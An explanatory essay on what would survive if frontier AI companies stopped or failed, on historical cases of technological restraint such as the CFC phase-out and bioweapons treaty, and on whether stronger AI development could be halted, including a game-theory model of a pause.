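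## What would remain if the AI companies stopped or failed?

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assume that the leading developers keep their money, staff and chips. A financial crash could take these away, or the companies might stop for other reasons. Work on stronger models would then slow or end. The knowledge of how to build AI, the existing models and their everyday use would last longer, though some would outlast others.

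### Written and unwritten knowledge

Researchers have published the main ideas behind language models, including the transformer design and the text-prediction method, and copies exist all over the world. Full instructions for building particular models are rarer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares 16 notable open-weight releases, none of which includes the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A public consortium in Switzerland, however, has released its model's parameters, data and training code.

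Some knowledge has never been written down. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but few could explain how. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, and because it passes from person to person through practice, it can die out even if every document survives. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi used this idea to challenge the common belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even computer programs with up to a million lines of code could not replace human judgment, and the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

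*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by Mackenzie and Spinardi, describes for a general audience how hard it was to copy the bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support, but still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of it. But Britain, whose scientists had worked on the original, also took longer than the Americans.

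MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if nobody designed nuclear weapons for about two generations, later builders would have to reinvent them. In the version that MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), they concede that these builders would know the task was possible, could borrow skills from related industries such as nuclear power, and might find a simpler route to a crude weapon.

These limits apply even more strongly to AI. Large language models are already known to work. Universities and small companies practice many of the necessary skills on small models, where a test can take hours and costs little, and even a crude model is useful. The most vulnerable skill is training at the largest scale, which only a handful of companies practice. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unplanned problems interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three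 hours. Teams learn to keep such a run going mainly by doing it. A crash lasting a few years would scatter the people with this skill, but most of them would still be alive and could be hired again.

### Downloaded models and rented ones

Users of a closed model send text to the developer's computers and get an answer back, without receiving the model. The developer can therefore ban users, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases a model's parameters. Other people can copy the parameters, remove the model's safeguards and run it on private computers that nobody monitors.

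If a company with a closed model failed, its customers would lose access when the servers shut down. The model itself would probably survive, since creditors would want to sell it. Even if every closed model disappeared, the best open-weight models would still be available, and they are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a public closed model first matched its score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the parameters on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo,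 was 177 days behind.

Other measures put open-weight models somewhat further behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index between January and May 2026. Mozilla calculates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data, which it converts to a 1.74-fold difference in time horizons. At that ratio, when the best closed model has a time horizon of 12 hours, the best open-weight model has a horizon of about seven hours.

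The gap is wider in cybersecurity. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The two results come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew over the summer.

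Losing all the closed models would therefore set the public back by roughly three to seven months. The loss would be larger if open-weight developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, or if the companies that make closed models have much stronger unreleased ones.

Anyone who has the file also needs enough hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, it takes up 3,000 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip holds 80, so it needs at least 38 of these chips. A university or a medium-sized company could manage that, but a household couldn't. However, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

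Open-weight models would keep their dangerous abilities along with their useful ones. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Defenders currently get some warning of such abilities because closed models usually acquire them first. If the companies that make closed models failed, defenders would lose that warning while attackers could still use open-weight models.

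### How much of the hardware would still run?

The world's stock of AI chips, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs), would shrink if nobody replaced the ones that wore out. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* quotes an unnamed Google architect as saying that heavily used AI chips last one to three years. If so, almost none of today's chips would still work in five years. But Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the claim to a pseudonymous investor's post, which appears to show an interview for a research firm. Such firms pay insiders hundreds of dollars to answer questions, which gives the insiders a reason to sound certain.

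Meta's training run is the source of another gloomy figure. Faulty chips caused 148 of the interruptions and faulty chip memory caused 72, which makes 220 in 54 days. For 16,384 chips, that is a yearly rate of

220 × (365 / 54) / 16,384 ≈ 9%.

Tom's Hardware treats this figure as the share of chips that fail each year. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) objects that Meta counted interrupted jobs, and that most memory errors need only a restart. Zeoli instead uses replacements at Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Staff there replaced six chips in all, which works out to 0.36% a year for Nvidia's A100 chips and 0.82% for the newer H100s.

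The H100 rate is based on only two replacements in 146 days, so the true rate could be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% interval). If a share f of the chips fails each year, the share still working after five years is (1 − f)⁵.

| Basis for the yearly failure rate | Rate | Still working after five years |
|---|---|---|
| A100 replacements at Delta | 0.36% | 98% |
| H100 replacements at Delta | 0.82% | 96% |
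| Upper end of the interval for H100s | 3% | 86% |
| Meta's interruptions, if each had destroyed a chip | 9% | 62% |

This calculation assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, but the Titan supercomputer shows that this assumption can be wrong. Titan started work in 2012 with 18,688 GPUs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) explains that they began to fail in 2016 because a small component on their circuit boards was corroding, and that heat and heavy use increased the risk. Goedecke reports that over 95% of GPUs in the best-cooled part of the machine survived for three years. After six years, survival ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, depending on their position. Even these figures come from a machine that went through three rounds of rework, according to the Oak Ridge paper.

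Most of today's chips are new. If the stock triples every year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old and eight-ninths is less than two years old. After five years without replacements, nearly all the chips would still be under seven years old. Cloud companies have kept chips running for longer than that. Google Cloud retired its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Zeoli says they still worked. So 85 to 95% of today's chips would probably still run after five years, or perhaps 60% if they shared a hidden defect like Titan's.

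Hardware failures matter more for training than for inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so one fault can stop them all. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects from the Delta supercomputer's records that larger systems would need 5 to 20% more capacity to cope with failures. If a machine fails during inference, the company can send customers' questions to another one.

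A chip may stop being worth running while it still works. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that AI chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than companies assume in their accounts, partly because Nvidia's newer GB200 is four to five times as fast at inference as the H100. But if nobody kept making and buying newer chips, the old ones would not become obsolete in this way, because they would still be the best available.

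In a milder crash, with new chips still on sale, the owner of an old chip would compare its earnings with its running costs. If a chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its power costs 15 cents an hour. If its work sells for less than that, the chip is worth almost nothing, as Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out. A buyer who got it cheaply from a bankrupt company would have little purchase price to recover. Some customers already expect old chips to stay useful. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s, a 2020 design, that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

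### Why people might keep using AI

People often keep a technology because many others already use it. The economist Brian Arthur called this increasing returns to adoption. As more people use a technology, they gain experience with it and companies spend more on improving it, which attracts more users while its rivals stagnate. MacKenzie concludes that technologies "may be best because they have triumphed". He adds that expecting a technology to succeed can help it succeed by drawing in inventors and investors. Politicians who say AI is here to stay may therefore make it slightly more likely to stay.

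Increasing returns can produce lock-in. Suppose every firm values its old way of working at 10, and values an AI tool at 6 plus 1 for every thousand firms that use it. At first no firm adopts the tool without a push, such as a free trial. Once more than 4,000 firms use it, every firm prefers it. With 10,000 users the tool is worth 16, so its price could rise by almost 6 before any firm wanted to go back. If the price rose by 7, firms would start to leave, and each departure would make the tool less valuable to the rest.

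AI fits this model only partly. Unlike a telephone, a chatbot works just as well if nobody else has one. Some of the increasing returns in AI come from companies spending their revenue on better models, and a crash would cut that spending. Arthur's argument is also mainly about why one technology beats another, so it better explains why a company might stay with one AI supplier than why nobody would ever work without AI.

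Dependence may be a stronger reason for people to keep using AI. MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about unpracticed skills also applies to the work that AI takes over. If a company stops training junior programmers or translators, it will have few experienced ones in ten years, so canceling its AI subscription won't be enough to return to the old way of working.

This is an example of a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

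Some authorities have restricted AI while little yet depends on it. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. Schools managed without generative AI until a few years ago, so they lose little by stopping, although they can't control what students do at home.

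In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported that the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Both cases show that people can stop using AI in a particular place, but neither comes close to a general withdrawal of AI.

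### What earlier collapses left behind

The first AI winter began after the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973 and concluded that it had fallen far short of its promises. The council then cut support at all but a few universities. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA shifted money toward projects with clear military uses and ended a large program on understanding speech. Small university groups carried on. At Stanford, researchers developed MYCIN, which used hundreds of hand-written rules to diagnose infections, and the AI industry of the 1980s grew out of such "expert systems".

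That industry also collapsed. Many expert systems ran on specialized computers called Lisp machines, whose market crashed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose computers caught up. Specialists also had to keep updating the rules, which cost so much that many companies let their systems fall out of use. DARPA cut its AI funding again.

Yet the method behind today's models survived this second winter. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had popularized backpropagation, a way to calculate how each parameter in a network should change to reduce the error. By the 1990s banks were using networks trained this way to read checks, and developers still train language models with it. The winters destroyed companies and products that needed constant upkeep, but a few poorly funded researchers were able to keep developing the ideas because their experiments ran on ordinary computers.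 If the AI companies stopped or failed, no university group could keep training frontier models on a hundred thousand chips.

Investment busts have also left behind equipment. Goedecke recalls that Americans built over 30,000 miles of railway in five years before the crash of 1873, when about a third of the railroad companies went bankrupt. The surviving companies bought the lines cheaply and ran trains on them for the next hundred years.

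The dot-com crash followed a similar course. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, and telecommunications companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt after laying far more optical cable than anyone needed. Other companies bought the cable and put it to use. Internet use kept growing, from about half of American adults in 2000 to about two-thirds in 2005, according to the Pew Research Center.

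An AI crash would leave behind less of lasting use than a railway or telecom crash, because railway lines and optical cables can serve for decades, while AI chips rarely stay in service for ten years. If chip performance per dollar kept improving 1.49 times a year, a new chip would offer about seven times as much for the money after five years. The buildings, power connections and cooling would last much longer. Goedecke estimates that these and the land make up 30 to 50% of a data center's cost.

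### What would still need money

After a crash, continued use of AI would depend largely on whether companies can answer users' questions without losing money. Goedecke believes they can, leaving aside the cost of training. If so, a bankrupt company's new owners could stop developing new models and run the existing ones at a profit. If companies now sell answers below cost, prices would rise and some customers would leave.

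Those customers could turn to cheaper models. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Those prices may also be below cost. But companies that host open-weight models don't have to recover the cost of training them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of chips and electricity.

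Payments from customers could therefore keep an old model in use, but its knowledge of the world would become outdated. Owners could slow this by connecting the model to a search engine or training it a little further on recent text.

Only the development of stronger models requires large investments before anyone knows whether they will pay off. The open-weight models that people could use if the closed ones disappeared also come from companies that spend heavily on training, so a crash that hit those companies too would leave only the models they had already released. In a shorter crash, the surviving companies could hire the experienced staff, buy the chips cheaply and start again.

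## Have societies given up or held back technologies before?

A financial crash would hold AI development back only until investors returned. A deliberate halt would have to last even while companies could profit by breaking it, and many people doubt that any society could manage that. Two research projects have searched history for examples of societies that did.

### How researchers choose their cases

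Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, surveys past cases of technological restraint in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog. Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. The survey also covers long delays that nobody intended. For example, English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas's working list has about 160 candidates, many of which need much more analysis.

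The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, looking for cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. A company that drops a product because it would lose money doesn't count. The researchers collect candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then record how much value each actor gave up and why. Their *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many plausible cases, but they have investigated only three: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

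Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. One of Grace's examples is the vaccine against strep A bacteria. American regulators banned human trials of it from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A infections were killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

### Seven cases

| What people stopped | Who gained from continuing | What could expose cheating | How long it held |
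|---|---|---|---|
| Making ozone-depleting chemicals | Makers of refrigerators, foams and sprays | Measurements of the air | Nearly 40 years so far |
| Supersonic passenger flights over US land | Aircraft makers and wealthy travelers | Sonic booms | 52 years, until a presidential order in 2025 |
| Developing biological weapons | Armed forces and the scientists they paid | Accidents and defectors | The Soviet Union never complied, but the treaty is still in force |
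| Some genetic engineering experiments | Competing laboratories | Publications and colleagues | Seven months |
| Starting pregnancies with edited embryos | Clinics and some parents | Births, if somebody reported them | Still holds in most countries |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Power companies and their customers | Nothing needed, since nobody can hide a power station | Since 2023 |
| Most gun making in Japan | Lords who might rebel | Official control of gunsmiths | About 250 years, though never a full ban |

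The clearest success is the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut and later end production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were damaging the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. A few companies made most CFCs. DuPont, the largest, came to support limits while it was developing replacements, so customers could still buy refrigerators. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

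Supersonic airliners also had a cheap substitute, the ordinary jet. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the usual time but burned far more fuel per passenger, and airlines flew only 14 of them. The US Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, and regulators banned supersonic passenger flights over land two years later because of the noise. Airlines could still fly supersonic over the ocean, but hardly any did, so cost explains more of this case than restraint does. Concorde retired in 2003. Engineers kept the know-how, and an American start-up flew a small supersonic test plane months before President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

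### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, partly because germs seemed unreliable and the country already had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned biological weapons internationally but set up no inspections.

At about the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to build a much larger program based on genetic engineering. Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) attributes the decision partly to distrust. Reporters had watched the United States destroy its weapons, but Soviet officials who visited a former American weapons site in 1972 complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists that the American program was continuing. American deception may have reinforced this belief. The Federation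 of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a covert campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret program.

Soviet biologists also wanted money. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a scientific adviser to the country's leaders, reportedly said that the Communist Party would never fund ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Several scientists who had worked in the program told Zilinskas and a co-author that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and used them to gain power and funding.

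The Soviet bioweapons program had five military sites and nearly 50 more under civilian cover, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Western governments had a strong clue in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the program's full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the program after the Soviet Union collapsed, though Zilinskas believes parts of it continue in Russia.

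The treaty's members are still arguing about how to check compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* reported in September 2026 that members had five negotiating days left to finish recommendations for a 2027 conference.

The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, yet they reached opposite conclusions about the military value of biological weapons. A weapon's low value therefore helps protect a ban only if every government agrees that the value is low.

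### Scientists who stopped their own work

In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous germs. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. American officials relaxed these rules from the late 1970s, as the feared harms had not appeared.

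Berg's group asked scientists for a short delay, not to give up the technology. The field was small, and its members depended on public grants and wanted to publish, so they had little to gain by cheating. The secret Soviet program had none of these pressures, and its scientists used the same techniques to work on weapons.

The limits on editing human embryos have lasted longer. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace notes that countries barely pursue this technology, even though it could make them more competitive and they have not explicitly coordinated to avoid it.

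So far, however, the temptation to edit embryos has been weak. Editing can cause unintended genetic changes, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead. A country that hoped for healthier or more intelligent workers would have to wait about 20 years for them. By late 2025, American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing, so the limits may be harder to maintain once the method is safer.

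### Restraint in one country

Germany gave up nuclear power, a technology that worked. Its government agreed to a phase-out in 2000, extended the reactors' lives in 2010, and returned to a phase-out after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Reactors had been supplying more than a fifth of the country's electricity, which Germany could replace with renewable energy, coal, gas and imports.

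Restrictions on nuclear power have sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* Such restrictions arise partly because people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong but give them little credit when it goes well. Opponents can also keep citing a memorable accident for decades.

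Restrictions on building reactors also slowed the technology's development. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut construction costs by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and protests reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper and safer. But one country's restraint tends not to extend to others, and France kept its reactors.

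Firearms in Japan are a famous but weak case. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, Japanese armies soon used them in huge numbers, and warriors supposedly then went back to swords. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the story popular, and Maas lists a 250-year ban under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603.

Historians object that the shoguns controlled gunsmiths and limited production but never banned guns outright. Lords kept guns in their arsenals, and the historian David Howell has shown that guns were also common in villages, where farmers used them to protect crops from wild animals. Demand for weapons fell largely because a long period of civil war had ended. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed quickly. At most, the case shows that a government without serious rivals can let a military technology stagnate until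 a rival appears.

### Do the lists contain only successes?

Both projects searched for cases of restraint, so they can't show how often attempts at restraint fail. The Catholic Church condemned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, and soldiers kept using them. European powers agreed in 1899 not to fire shells filled with poison gas, but gas became a common weapon in the First World War. A list of technologies that nobody pursued would leave out failures like these.

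Maas thinks people are more likely to make the opposite mistake. Dangerous weapons and failed treaties are easy to remember, but a technology that nobody built leaves few records, and people later assume it would never have worked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) offers some support for this, finding that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

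Unbuilt technologies are poor evidence either way, though, because nobody can be sure they would have worked. Maas includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as dangerous. He also includes electric cars, which he says declined in the early 1900s because drivers saw gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring. The short range of early batteries explains the decline at least as well.

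AI Impacts has a similar doubt about its own cases, because it is often unclear who would have benefited. It estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but those benefits would be spread around the world. A large country could still be tempted to act alone, because receiving just 1% of the lowest estimated benefit would bring it $10 billion a year, enough to cover the highest estimated cost.

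Looking at every case is fairer than listing only the successes. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries undertook or considered. Ten countries are known or believed to have built the weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled them, so about 70% of the programs produced no weapons. That is a lot of restraint for such a powerful weapon. But many of the countries that stopped were protected by a nuclear-armed ally, and the ten that went ahead were enough to keep the weapons in existence.

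The case of CFCs alone shows that people don't always pursue a profitable technology. Estimating the chance that restraint would work for AI is much harder, and depends on how closely AI resembles the cases where restraint worked.

### How AI compares

Restraint held best where people could get most of the benefit another way, as with refrigerators that use different chemicals. For AI, the substitute might be weaker or more specialized systems. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* discusses a proposal to keep building "tool AI" but give up systems that are general, autonomous and highly capable all at once. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, suspects this would sacrifice more of the benefits than its supporters hope.

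AI also has far more military and commercial value than most technologies people have given up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favors preparing for a global halt, but concedes that the technologies in similar past cases often offered modest short-term benefits. AI would probably be extremely useful to economies and armies before its development had to stop.

More money is also at stake now. In 2023, AI Impacts pointed out that its cases involved far more value than the roughly $100 billion a year then going into AI. Nine large cloud companies alone are on course to spend nearly ten times that in 2026. Unlike the benefits of a cooler climate, AI revenue also goes to particular companies, which know what they would lose.

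Chip production is more favorable to restraint because, as with CFCs, a few companies control the essential steps. Carlsmith considers this a significant source of leverage. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, although most AI chips are still in American data centers.

The largest data centers are about as hard to hide as nuclear reactors, but outsiders can't easily tell what they are being used for. AI Impacts notes that a data center training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

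Research on better training methods is even harder to monitor, because much of it needs no special building. Carlsmith gives this as one reason a halt would be difficult to sustain for decades. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²³ after five years, close to what GPT-3 took in 2020. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. But a halt would probably slow this progress too, since many past gains appeared only in very large training runs.

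A technology that hundreds of millions of people use every week seems unlikely to provoke the public revulsion that the edited babies did. But people can like a chatbot and still oppose stronger models, and a serious accident could change opinion quickly, as Fukushima did in Germany. Maas adds that projects were easier to stop when they needed long development before they could earn anything, or when they belonged to a single institution. AI developers, by contrast, compete with one another and can sell each new model while they work on the next.

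A taboo among scientists works best early, before many people have built careers in the field, and it can break suddenly. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006. The number of papers rose more than 20-fold within two years, according to AI Impacts.

Partial restraint may be enough for some purposes. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country reduces the danger with every plant it doesn't build. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, rules as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough. Slowing the growth of AI is a more modest goal, and a few large countries might achieve it even if others refused to join.

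Jeffrey Heninger, who researched AI Impacts' three cases, argues in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent proliferation. If so, governments could delay the next frontier model more easily than they could recall models people have already downloaded.

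## Could the development of stronger AI be halted now?

A halt would mean that nobody trains models stronger than today's best, although people could go on using existing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons mostly support the claim that it is undesirable. He thinks that AI has great benefits, that companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, so he evidently considers a halt by one company feasible. Getting everyone else to stop too would be harder.

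### Why stopping looks impossible

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier.

The private gains at stake are enormous. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion, nearly as much as the US economy produces in a year. The figure is a sales pitch, but even 1% of it would be three times the yearly revenue that Todd counted for OpenAI and Anthropic together in July.

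The cost of reaching a given level of ability also keeps falling. If methods become three times as efficient each year and chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar, the cost of the same result falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year. At that rate, matching Grok 4, which cost about $500 million to train, would cost under $6 million after three years. An agreement to halt development, which now has to bind a handful of companies, would then have to bind every organization with a few million dollars to spend. A halt would probably slow the fall in costs but not end it.

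No authority governs all the parties, either. Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI's risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back may also face legal trouble, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination will need government support for this reason. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get all the frontier developers to agree.

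### The race as a game

Two rivals may both keep developing stronger AI even if both would prefer that everyone stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows this with a game in which two countries each choose to pause or advance. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff, and the second is country B's.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
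| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan chose the inputs for illustration. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of the technology is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one advances alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, but a country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

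Country A does better by advancing whether B pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). The same is true for B, so both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Greater fear changes the result. The next table puts higher chances of catastrophe into Gan's formulas and leaves the other inputs alone.

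| Chance of catastrophe if one advances, and if both do | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | Advance (3.2 against 2.5) | Advance (1.0 against 0.6) |
| 35% and 40% | Pause (2.5 against 2.45) | Advance (1.0 against 0.45) |
| 35% and 60% | Pause (2.5 against 2.45) | Pause (0.45 against 0.4) |

With risks of 35% and 60%, each country should stop regardless of what the other does, because even winning the race is too dangerous. With risks of 35% and 40%, each country wants to do what the other does. Both could then pause, and neither would have a reason to break the pause, but a country would need to be about 92% sure that its rival would stop before it stopped itself. Governments' choices in the game depend on the risks they believe they face, even if those beliefs are wrong.

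Verification can make stopping rational without any extra fear. Suppose both countries agree to pause under Gan's original payoffs, where each gets 2.5 if both comply. If one secretly advances and the other finds out in time, the other restarts its program and both get 1.0. With a chance q of timely detection, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which falls to 2.5 when q is about 32%. Inspectors don't have to catch most cheaters, because a cheater who gets caught loses 1.5 and a successful one gains only 0.7. A government might still want much better odds, since a rival who cheated at that level of monitoring would succeed about two times out of three.

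Rivalry between companies in the same country is easier to overcome, because a government can punish those that break the rules. In Gan's original game, a fine of more than 0.7 for advancing would make pausing the better choice in every case. One national law could therefore end a race between American companies, whereas ending a race between states requires an agreement that both sides keep finding worthwhile.

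### The case that people can choose

In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024) objects to technological determinism, the belief that nobody can stop an innovation once people start working on it. He compares AI with smartphones, which seemed unavoidable until evidence of harm to teenagers led American school districts to ban them. The bans are good evidence that people can change how they use a technology, but weak evidence that they can halt its development, since phone makers kept releasing better phones.

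The journalist Garrison Lovely applies the argument to AI development itself in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that "technology happens because it is possible". Lovely replies that the computing power needed to train GPT-2 existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained it, but nobody had used it that way because people didn't know whether it was worth doing. This shows that a technology doesn't get built just because it is possible, but the example is less reassuring now that everyone knows the method works.

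Lovely also argues that it matters a great deal whether human-level AI arrives in five years or 100, even though someone may well build it eventually if humanity lasts long enough. Governments have reasons to prefer the longer wait, because they care about employment and social stability as well as growth.

Frontier training needs chips from a few suppliers and data centers that are hard to hide. All the most advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Governments might therefore be able to regulate AI development without controlling "every line of written code", which a technology entrepreneur quoted by Lovely claimed they would have to do. Lovely suggests rules that affect only developers able to spend more than $100 million on a training run. But if costs fell 4.5-fold a year, a developer could match a $500 million model for less than $100 million after about 13 months,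 so governments would have to keep lowering the threshold.

Some critics think that calling AI inevitable helps make it so. In *The Myth of Inevitable AI*, Furze (2025) argues that a technology becomes inevitable through "our collective decision to stop questioning" it. In Gan's game, this is right when the risks are 35% and 40%, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too, and the expectation comes true. But with the original risks of 20% and 40%, both countries race whatever they expect, so changing attitudes would achieve nothing without a treaty.

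The atomic bomb may be a real case of the first kind. Lovely points out that the United States built it partly because it mistakenly believed Germany was ahead. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who is unsure when, or even whether, anyone would otherwise have built one.

Lovely also asks why people who think human-level AI is inevitable bother to convince anybody. One innocent reason could be to help others prepare, as flood warnings do. But Eisikovits notes that companies that sell AI profit when customers think they have no choice.

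### What companies and governments stopped in 2026

| Who acted | What they stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Access to Anthropic's two most advanced models | June 12 to July 1 |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced August 18 |
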